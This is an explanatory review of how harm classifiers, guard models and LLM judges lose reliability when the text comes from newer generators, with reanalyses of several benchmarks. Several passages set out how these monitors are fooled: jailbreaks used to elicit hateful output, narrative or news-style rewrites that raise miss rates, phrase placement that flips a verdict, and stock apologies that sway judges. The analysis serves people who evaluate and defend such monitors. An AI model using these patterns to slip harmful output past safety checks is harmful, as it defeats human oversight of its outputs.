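# Formal limits on safety classifiers when generator outputs drift from training data

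## What does a harm classifier do, and what changes when a new model writes the text?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text, or a prompt and its reply, as harmful or not. News sites run these classifiers on readers' comments, and companies that deploy language models run them on users' requests and the models' answers. Researchers use them to measure how often a model produces harmful text.

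Developers train a harm classifier on one body of text, often comments that people posted years ago, and then apply it to the outputs of language models, called generators, which their makers keep replacing. The error rate measured on the original text may not hold for these outputs. Domain adaptation, a branch of statistical learning theory, studies how well the first error rate predicts the second, and under what assumptions.

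Building a classifier starts with labeled texts. For the data behind Unitary's *Detoxify*, a free toxicity detector, up to ten annotators rated each comment on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic", or chose "Hard to Say". Training then adjusts the model's parameters until texts marked as toxic get high scores and the others get low ones. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in a live application, which submits every prompt-response pair to the classifier, gets back "safe" or "unsafe", and passes or blocks the pair.

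### The kinds in use

Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017, is the best-known detector built for human posts. It scores short texts for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report a peak of 500 million requests a day and found 241 papers that use or study the service. It also became a standard tool for machine text. In 61 of those papers, researchers used it to grade language models' outputs or screen the prompts for testing them, and in 29 they used it to filter training text for language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration.

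Detoxify is the open alternative, and it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity because it was trained on the Wikipedia and news-site comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Unitary still maintains the code and updated it for current versions of Python on October 14, 2026. But the last new model weights in its update log date from October 2021, so anyone who installs Detoxify today gets a classifier trained before ChatGPT was released. Unitary warns that the classifier is likely to label text containing swear words as toxic, whatever the author's tone.

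A guard model is a language model. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning (training further) its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on labelled prompts and responses. The guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists which of fourteen categories were violated. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the score is the probability of the answer's first token, or word piece, and the deployer can set a threshold on it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote many of the responses in the English training data, so the machine-written text the classifier has seen comes from particular models.

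Llama Guard 4, the successor, accepts the list of forbidden categories as editable text in its prompt, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation. In August 2026 the menu beside Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still listed Llama Guard 4, so Meta still offers it, but the listing doesn't show that Meta has retrained it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a new guard model on August 4, 2026, for which the deployer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question. The software rescales the model's raw values for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), guard models now filter live traffic and also serve as measuring instruments when researchers deliberately attack a model to see what it will produce.

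An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a written policy and a text and returns a label. It needs no safety training. Sandoval and Topcu used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano this way to label two public datasets, and its labels matched the human ones on about 92% and 93% of items. That is good agreement, but a judge that differs from people on roughly one item in thirteen gives only a rough measure of a classifier with a false-positive rate near 1%. Sandoval and Topcu consider such a judge impractical for checking every item of live traffic. Some companies do it anyway, and *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) treats LLM judges as an established guardrail in business applications. A judge's labels may also change if the vendor changes or retires the underlying model.

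The smallest classifiers, called probes, take a language model's hidden states as input instead of words. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a text, and a probe reads one of these lists. Sandoval and Topcu attached probes to Llama Guard 3 at the point where it is about to produce its verdict, where the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Each probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones, and each estimates the probability that the verdict contradicts the deployer's policy. If the estimate is above 50%, the system flips the verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this recovered between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier alone had missed. This is research code from 2026, not a maintained product. A developer can also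 attach probes to the generator, which avoids running a second large model.

### Error rates, and why accuracy hides them

A classifier can fail in two directions. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes (its complement is known as recall). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither depends on how common harm is. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, depends on it heavily. With harm rate π (the share of all texts that are harmful), miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

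precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

A hypothetical classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 texts at three different harm rates.

| Harm rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 500 | 900 | 91% | 98.6% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 990 | 49% | 98.96% | 99.0% |
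| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a harm rate of 1%, about half of its alarms are false, and at 0.1%, more than nine in ten are. Accuracy, the share of all texts it labels correctly, rises slightly as the harm rate falls. In the last two rows, a program that flags nothing would have higher accuracy than the classifier.

Accuracy also barely changes when a classifier starts missing far more harmful texts. Suppose that 0.1% of texts are harmful and the share of them that the classifier misses rises from 5% to 50%. Accuracy falls by only 0.045 percentage points. Any guarantee about average error has this weakness when harm is rare, and most of the theory is about average error.

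A classifier's published precision depends on how much of the test set is harmful. For English responses, Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 94.7%, a miss rate of 6.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. Together, these figures imply that about 43% of the test responses were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

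The source is the distribution the classifier was trained on, and the target is the distribution it is now applied to. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a person's corporate mailbox and then used on their private one, where it may classify ordinary personal mail as spam. In the standard problem, there are plenty of labelled source examples and few or no labelled target examples.

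Source S and target T are each distributions over pairs: a text x and its correct label y. Any such distribution splits into factors in two ways:

S(x, y) = S(x) · S(y|x) = S(y) · S(x|y).

The first product multiplies how often each text occurs by how probable each label is for that text. The second multiplies how common each label is by how often each text occurs among those with that label. The name for each kind of shift indicates which factor changed and which stayed the same.

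Under covariate shift, some texts become more or less common, but the correct label for each text stays the same. The typical case is a model update that introduces a new style. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful texts written bluntly and 32% of those written in polite, well-organised prose. If one in ten harmful texts from the old generator is polite, the miss rate is 5%. If six in ten from the new generator are polite, the miss rate is 20%, even though the correct labels and the classifier's verdict on each text are unchanged. The classifier was already weak on polite texts, but they were rare in the source data. Lek and colleagues give a reason to expect such weaknesses on some kinds of text: a guard model learns to predict a single verdict word, and it can do this using any surface feature that separates the training examples. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit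 card details" to another place in the request could reverse the verdict.

Label shift is a change in the harm rate while the distributions of harmful texts and of harmless texts each stay the same. An update that made the generator refuse more often, and changed nothing else, would cause label shift. If it cut harmful outputs from 1% to 0.1% of the total, the miss rate and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but precision would drop from 49% to 9%. The probability of harm at a given score would also change. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a sample that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.9 meant exactly a 90% probability on that sample, it would mean about 8% in a stream with a harm rate of 1%.

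If every text has one undisputed label, label shift is a special case of covariate shift. This no longer holds when annotators disagree about some texts, because a lower harm rate then makes the harmful reading of those texts less probable.

With concept shift, the correct label for the same text changes, usually because somebody revised the policy. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by adding a clause that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful yet. Llama Guard 3 and a second classifier, Beaver, had been trained only on content categories. On one of the two datasets, the share of violations they caught was about twelve percentage points lower for the new clause than for the clauses they were trained on. No amount of unlabelled text could have taught them the new rule. Guard models with an editable policy can avoid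 retraining, but Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt define harm, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

All three definitions assume a fixed classifier, but hosted classifiers can change. Jigsaw, for example, retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. The texts were identical, so the drop came from changes to the classifier.

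Probes can also fail when the model they read changes. A probe's input is a hidden state, which depends on both the text and the model that computes it. If the probe reads the generator and the developer updates the generator, the same sentence can produce a different list of numbers that the probe's old weights no longer fit. A probe on a separate guard model avoids this problem when only the generator changes, but not when the guard model changes. Sandoval and Topcu therefore refit their probes whenever they fine-tune the underlying classifier.

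Pure cases are rare because a single release changes several things at once. Training a generator to refuse more also changes the style of its harmless answers. The harmful outputs that remain are the ones the new safety training failed to prevent, not a random sample of the old ones, so the distribution of harmful texts changes and the label-shift assumption fails. A more capable model attracts different requests and can cause harm that the old policy didn't cover, which is a reason to rewrite the policy at about the same time. Lek and colleagues list poor calibration after a change of responding model as a known weakness of guard models.

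These causes can produce the same flag rate. The classifier in the table flags 1.94% of all texts when the harm rate is 1%. Suppose that it flags 1.09% after an update. The harm rate may have fallen to 0.1%, with the classifier working as well as before. Or the harm rate may still be 1%, with harmful outputs now taking a form that the classifier misses 90% of the time.

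## Do detectors trained on human posts fail on text from newer models?

We can distinguish these two explanations by labeling the new model's text. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such labels for text from six language models, ran eight hate speech detectors on it, and concluded that detectors become less effective on text from newer models. Its data support a narrower claim, because Perspective's false-positive rate nearly tripled between GPT-3.5's text and GPT-4's, but its miss rate fell.

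### The HateBench experiment

Shen and colleagues generated the texts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. They gave each model six one-line prompts, such as "Say something positive about" or "Say something toxic about" an identity group. The 34 groups covered race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation and disability. They ran each prompt three times in plain form and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training, for a total of 11,016 outputs. Two of the researchers labelled each output by hand, and a third added a label when they disagreed. After they dropped 3,178 refusals, 7,838 samples remained, of which 3,641 were hateful. The jailbreaks produced 91% of the hateful samples, so the set mostly shows the hate these models write when jailbroken.

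Two of the detectors, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, are commercial services. The other six are open models trained on tweets, comments and other text written by people: two versions of Detoxify and four popular downloads (LFTW, TweetHate, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain).

Shen and colleagues scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

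TP is the number of hateful texts caught, FP the number of harmless texts flagged, and FN the number of hateful texts missed. They computed F1 once with hateful texts as the class to find and once with harmless texts, then averaged the two to get macro-F1. The "Human" column below shows scores on MHS, a set of human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | Human | OPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Baichuan2 | Dolly2 | Vicuna |
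|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.715 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.885 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.726 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.899 | 0.852 | 0.909 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.595 | 0.741 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.844 | 0.747 | 0.835 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.543 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.784 |
| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.895 | 0.784 | 0.892 |
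| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.787 | 0.949 |
| HSBERT | 0.548 | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.885 | 0.788 | 0.880 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.653 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.849 | 0.676 | 0.828 |

The detectors' scores don't follow the models' ages. OPT, from May 2022, is the oldest of the six models, and its text was the hardest for LFTW and TweetHate and among the hardest for most of the others. Baichuan2 came out after GPT-3.5, yet six of the eight detectors did better on Baichuan2. The evidence that detectors do worse on newer models is therefore limited to one pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and TweetHate's score barely dropped between those two. Unreliable labels may partly explain the low scores on OPT. The researchers' agreement on its often garbled output was only 0.610 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.961 for GPT-4.

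### Where the loss on GPT-4 lies

Perspective labelled 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples correctly, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Those two figures, the F1 scores and the sample counts let us estimate how many hateful texts Perspective missed. Its overall precision and recall then give the totals for the other four models.

| Text from | Hateful | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless | Flagged | False-positive rate |
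|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 69 | 6% | 422 | 78 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 7 | 2% | 726 | 390 | 54% |
| The other four | 2,241 | 408 | 18% | 3,049 | 454 | 15% |
| All six | 3,641 | 484 | 13% | 4,197 | 922 | 22% |

Seven texts is a small sample for estimating a rate, but nothing here suggests that Perspective missed hateful text from GPT-4 more often. Most of the hateful text it missed came from the four open models, which are smaller and write less fluently.

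The share of hateful samples also fell, which affects F1. It was about 72% for GPT-3.5 (1,079 of 1,501) and 31% for GPT-4 (321 of 1,047). If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates at GPT-4's share of hateful samples, its macro-F1 would have been about 0.84. The rest of the fall, from 0.84 to 0.621, comes from the extra false alarms.

Swearing is the most likely cause. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples and 17% of GPT-3.5's, often as emphasis in praise of a group. Unitary warns that Detoxify can mistake such swearing for toxicity. But GPT-4 doesn't normally swear this often, so the jailbreaks probably caused it. If so, the 54% is a poor estimate of the false-positive rate on GPT-4's ordinary output. Shen and colleagues also think GPT-4's wider vocabulary and less natural phrasing make its text harder for detectors to classify. That could explain some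 errors, but it doesn't fit well with the lower miss rate on GPT-4's text.

TweetHate may have held up because it flags less. Across all six models, its published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 19%, compared with about 19% and 10% for Moderation. TweetHate has the best F1 of the eight detectors but misses almost twice as much hate as Moderation, so anyone who cares mainly about missed harm would rank Moderation higher.

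### Human posts were harder than most model text

Detectors trained on people's posts usually scored higher on language models' text than on human comments. This was true in 46 of the 48 pairings of a detector with a model, and the exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT. If distance from the training data were enough to cause failure, the detectors should have done best on the human comments.

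The prompts may explain part of this. Each one asks for a remark about a single named group, and the answers tend to name the group and insult it. When Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time, group names and plain insults such as "inferior" and "weak" moved the detectors' scores most. Machine-written abuse may also be repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-32B used one expletive more than 15,000 times, over twice the count of the most common toxic term in the human data. The paper's experiments trained models to remove toxicity, not to detect it, so they only suggest why detection might be easier.

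Distance from human text may still matter somewhat. When Shen and colleagues plotted samples in two dimensions, GPT-4's samples were farther from the human ones than the other models' were, and they suggest this as a reason for the low scores. But such plots distort distances, and the human posts were widely scattered. Human text also comes from more than one distribution, and Detoxify's Original version, which was trained on Wikipedia comments, scored markedly lower on human text from other places.

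Different people labelled the two sides, which also weakens the comparison. Three specialists labelled the model text, while thousands of crowd workers rated the human comments for severity, and researchers must then choose the cutoff for hate. As a check, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs several of the same detectors on HateBench's samples and on three human datasets instead of one: MHS and two collections of posts, HateXplain and Davidson. The F1 scores here are for the hateful class only.

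| Detector | Model text (HateBench) | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.754 | 0.635 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.781 | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| LFTW | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.823 | 0.667 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.843 | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.578 |

Model text was easier to classify than HateXplain and MHS posts for all five detectors. The tweets in Davidson were easier than model text for LFTW and for Cardiff-RoBERTa, which builds on a model of Twitter language. Zhang and colleagues removed posts that annotators had called offensive but not hateful. Those are borderline cases, so the full human datasets would probably have been even harder.

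Of the detectors trained only on machine-written samples, DeBERTa-v3 did best, scoring 0.889 on HateBench's text and between 0.709 and 0.788 on the human sets. Training on similar text probably raised its score on HateBench. But detectors trained on human posts also did worse on most human posts than on HateBench's samples, which suggests that those samples are simply easier to classify.

Detectors can perform worse on unfamiliar topics than on text from an unfamiliar source. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on six topics that became prominent after the older datasets were collected, including masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot. OpenAI's Moderation scored 0.487 overall and 0.124 on hate about masks. Cardiff-RoBERTa's overall score rose from 0.611 to 0.727 after further training on only 540 machine-written samples about the new topics.

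Whether a human or a model wrote the text can also change which groups a detector works poorly for. On human comments, Perspective did better on text about gay people (F1 0.804) than on text about straight people (0.757). On model text it did worse on text about gay people (0.667) than on text about straight people (0.834), a reversal that an average over all groups would not show.

ToxicChat, a 2023 benchmark that predates these studies, showed that detectors built for social media did poorly on prompts that users typed to a chatbot. People wrote those prompts, so the result concerns a new setting more than machine-written text.

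### What the 2026 replication adds

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study by running the original prompts on the same six models and on GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. The 16,524 outputs were too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. On HateBench's hand-labelled samples, GPT-5-mini had correctly labelled 92% of the hateful texts but had also labelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless ones as hateful. Labels with that error rate are accurate enough to show large differences between detectors, but not to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 6%.

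The original paper didn't state its thresholds. Becker and colleagues reconstructed them from the released scores, but then used whichever threshold gave each detector the highest F1. On the original samples, most overall F1 scores were close to the first study's. Perspective scored 0.819, compared with 0.821 originally, and TweetHate scored 0.844, compared with 0.864. The main exception was Detoxify's Unbiased version, whose F1 rose from 0.730 to 0.811 and whose miss rate fell from 24% to 8%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to an updated model, but Unitary's log lists no new weights since 2021, so the new threshold is the likelier cause. Choosing a threshold this way requires labels, which a company usually lacks when it has just switched to a new generator.

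Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5" than on GPT-3.5, but the support for this is thin. Their per-model scores come from the original HateBench samples, so the GPT-4 result rescores the same texts, none of which were generated by GPT-5. The scores also seem to use a different F1 formula from the original results. Perspective gets 0.933 on GPT-3.5 and 0.613 on GPT-4, almost exactly the values the original results imply if F1 counts only the hateful class. The apparent improvement on GPT-3.5, from 0.878 to 0.933, would then come from the change in metric rather than a change in the detector.

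The newly generated text doesn't supply the missing evidence. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful samples. Both jailbreaks had apparently stopped working on GPT-4, which had produced 321 hateful samples in the first study, and the other two models refused more than 80% of the prompts. Without hateful texts, a detector's miss rate can't be measured, and its F1 for the hateful class is zero if it flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. The false-positive rate on the three models' 1,330 harmless texts would have been useful, but Becker and colleagues don't report it. Mistral-Instruct wrote 1,253 hateful samples, more than any other model. These could have been used to test the claim, but the paper only gives scores for all nine models pooled. On that pool, Perspective scored 0.835, slightly higher than on the original set, and a newer version of OpenAI's Moderation scored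 0.891, perhaps partly because another OpenAI model supplied the labels.

Even when every generator produces some hate, F1 is a poor way to compare a detector's performance across generators, because it depends on how much of the text is hateful. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models identical prompts, and the hateful share of the usable answers ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the hateful texts and flags 10% of the harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. Its F1 for the hateful class would be 0.39 on GPT-4o-mini's text and 0.77 on Llama's. A reader who saw only those scores would think the detector had failed on GPT-4o-mini's text.

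### Hate without hostile words

Language models given a short prompt for something "toxic" mostly write open insults. A capable model can also write hostility as a calm argument, and detectors do much worse on these arguments. For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) took 4,745 hateful posts written by people, extracted the hostile conclusion of each, and had language models build an argument for it. The resulting text states only a widely shared value and a claim about the group. For example, it might say that groups that increase crime harm the community and that a certain group increases crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled.

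Three older-style detectors, all small models trained on labelled hate speech, missed far more of the arguments than of the original posts.

| Detector | Miss rate, original human posts | Miss rate, model-written arguments |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 22% | 62% |
| HateRoBERTa | 31% | 88% |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 75% | 100% |

Some of those misses may be correct verdicts, because in a check of 500 of the arguments, a majority of three annotators found a hostile position in only 85%. But even if every argument HateRoBERTa flagged was among that 85%, it still missed about 86% of the arguments that took a hostile position.

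The size of the drop is weaker evidence of what a deployed classifier would miss. Su and colleagues required the texts to pass a safety filter during generation, which selects for arguments that automated tools miss. They also left harmless texts out of the main test, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The texts also differed in form, not only in who wrote them. When annotators saw generated arguments mixed with real Twitter posts of the same subtle kind, they told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People already write this way, so the detectors would probably miss much of the human version too. A new generator could make this kind of text more common, which would be covariate shift.

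Su and colleagues designed these texts to stay within the usual rules against slurs and threats, so a platform that wants them removed may have to change its policy first. It would then face concept shift as well as a new style.

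## Do guard models and LLM judges hold up when the writer or the style changes?

Unlike most of the detectors discussed so far, guard models were trained partly on language models' answers, and LLM judges were trained on many kinds of text. This helps, but their error rates still change when another model writes the text or when the same content appears in another style. The size of the change varies a lot between classifiers.

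### The same answers, retold as a story

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of 100 answers while keeping their content. The answers, half of them harmful, came from a public dataset in which three people had labelled each item. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels, made without access to the original labels, matched them on every list and story and on 99% of the news items. This is close to pure covariate shift, since changing the style almost never changed the correct label.

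The researchers ran four classifiers on each version: Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge. The HarmBench judge is a Llama 2 model that the developers of the HarmBench safety benchmark fine-tuned to grade test results.

| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Bullet points | News | Story | False-positive rate, original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
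| HarmBench judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points. The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the originals and 18 of the stories, and that increase is probably not due to chance. Even if the judge caught the story versions of all 6 originals it had missed, chance would produce a change this lopsided only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which is too small a change to rule out chance.

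The three classifiers that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones, so the narrative style pushed their verdicts towards "safe". Because the two changes partly offset each other, WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. Llama Guard 3 flagged more stories of both kinds.

Three of the four classifiers were released after the dataset, and Eiras and colleagues note that their developers may have trained on it or on very similar data. If so, the scores on the original answers are inflated, and part of the rise in misses may come from losing that advantage.

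A single stock phrase can also sway a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general language models which of two answers was safer. In one test the answers were identical except that one began with an apology typical of refusals, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer with the apology almost every time, Command R favoured the one without it, and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. A judge's agreement with human labels was a poor predictor of whether such phrases would sway it.

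The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate with the judge by at most 15 percentage points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points. These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But the experiment suggests how a generator that apologises more could get a better safety score without being any safer.

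### Whose answers were in the training set?

A guard model may do well on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its training data. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a range of guard models on public benchmarks of labelled answers and reported the miss rates separately. Three of the models come from teams that also built one of the benchmarks.

| Guard model | BeaverTails | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
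|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 13% | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| HarmBench judge | 28% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| WildGuard | 21% | 9% | 15% | 33% |

BeaverDam's training data came from BeaverTails, and a single small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the answers in the BeaverTails test set. BeaverDam missed 13% of the harmful answers in that set and about three times as many on the other benchmarks. The HarmBench judge did best on HarmBench, partly because it flagged answers readily, including 28% of the harmless ones. WildGuard, by contrast, had its highest miss rate of the four benchmarks on its own developers' test. The benchmarks also differ in their prompts and definitions of harm, so the table can't show how much of any gap comes from the writer.

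In an appendix, Choi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with ExpGuard, their guard model for finance, medicine and law. They had used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a 2023 model, to write the harmful answers in its training data because older models comply with harmful requests more readily. For the test, they had a newer and larger model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, write the answers instead. They kept the proportions of safe and unsafe labels the same and retrained the guard model.

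| Test set for answers | F1, older generator's answers in training | F1, newer generator's answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard's own specialist test | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| BeaverTails | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| Average of the five public sets | 78.5 | 74.3 |

The drop on the public sets is much better established than the gain on the specialist test. When Choi and colleagues trained the original version with three random seeds, its public average varied only between 78.5 and 78.8, so a drop of 4.2 points is far larger than the variation between seeds. The specialist score varied between 91.4 and 93.3, and the new score of 94.5, from a single run, is only slightly above that range. More than half of the public drop comes from Aegis 2.0 alone.

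Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in style. Older or smaller models wrote the answers in many public benchmarks, and the 2023 generator probably writes more like them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the resemblance. Style matching doesn't easily explain the gain on the specialist test, because that test came from the same pipeline as the original training data, so the older generator probably wrote its answers too. Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to the stronger model writing more accurate harmful answers in specialist fields, which would make better training examples.

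The released version keeps the older generator because it gave more balanced results. That choice makes sense if the public benchmarks resemble the text the guard model will read, but they may not for a company about to deploy a 2026 generator. A guard model trained on newer text could score lower on these benchmarks and still do better in use. The comparison reports only F1, so it doesn't show whether the 12-point drop on Aegis 2.0 came from missed harm or false alarms.

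### Four judges on outputs that a fifth had flagged

The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four judges across four generators. The generators were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and a small and a large version of Gemma 3. The researchers sent them 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both in plain form and with several kinds of jailbreak. Another judge, StrongREJECT, then screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper attaches the percentages 78% and 22% the wrong way round, but it also reports that ratings thin out towards the harmful end of the scale, which agrees with the counts.)

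The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts for every pairing of generator and jailbreak, so guessing would be right half the time. The four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge) averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the large Gemma.

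Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the jailbreaks.

The screening step accounts for an unknown part of these poor results. StrongREJECT flagged every text in the balanced subset, so it would score exactly 50% there even if it were an excellent judge. Suppose that the generators had produced 150,000 outputs, 1,500 of them harmful, and that StrongREJECT had flagged only the 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless texts that people went on to label. Its miss rate would be about 4%, its false-positive rate 3.5% and its accuracy 96.5%. Yet only 22% of the texts it flagged would be harmful, and its accuracy on a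 balanced sample of them would be 50%.

Any judge that makes similar mistakes will also score near 50% on such a sample. The study describes hard cases, since StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless text in the sample. It can't measure any judge's miss rate on all outputs, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different policies on what counts as harmful. The human raters looked for willingness to comply, so they could count instructions as harmful even if they would never work. The judges' developers had their own definitions. Sandoval and Topcu had already found that Llama Guard 3 did worse when the policy counted agreement to help as a violation.

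A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to consult several. To test this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* defines a concordance score for each output. If a share p of the judges call the output harmful, the score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the judges' verdicts, which is largest when they split evenly. With four judges, the agreement score S is 1 if all agree, about 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split two against two. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

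The judges also tended to make the same errors. On texts that the other three judges all got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed at its usual level of just over 50%. The screening probably strengthened this effect too, because it selected harmless texts with features that mislead such judges. But a company that uses a second judge to confirm the first one's alarms would be working with this kind of text, and on these texts the second judge's verdict added little information.

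### When the confidence is wrong

A deployer may use a guard model's score as well as its verdict, for example to send uncertain cases to a person. This works if the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8, for instance, are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models, including three generations of Llama Guard. They found that the models were overconfident and became less reliable when the answers came from different generators.

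The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Choi and colleagues also report it for their benchmarks. BeaverDam's error was 1.4% on BeaverTails, its training dataset, and 11.1% on HarmBench. Llama Guard 3's was 4.9% on WildGuardTest and 25.6% on BeaverTails. As before, these datasets differ in their prompts and policies as well as their writers.

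Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helps. If z is the guard model's raw value for "unsafe" minus its raw value for "safe", the adjusted score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

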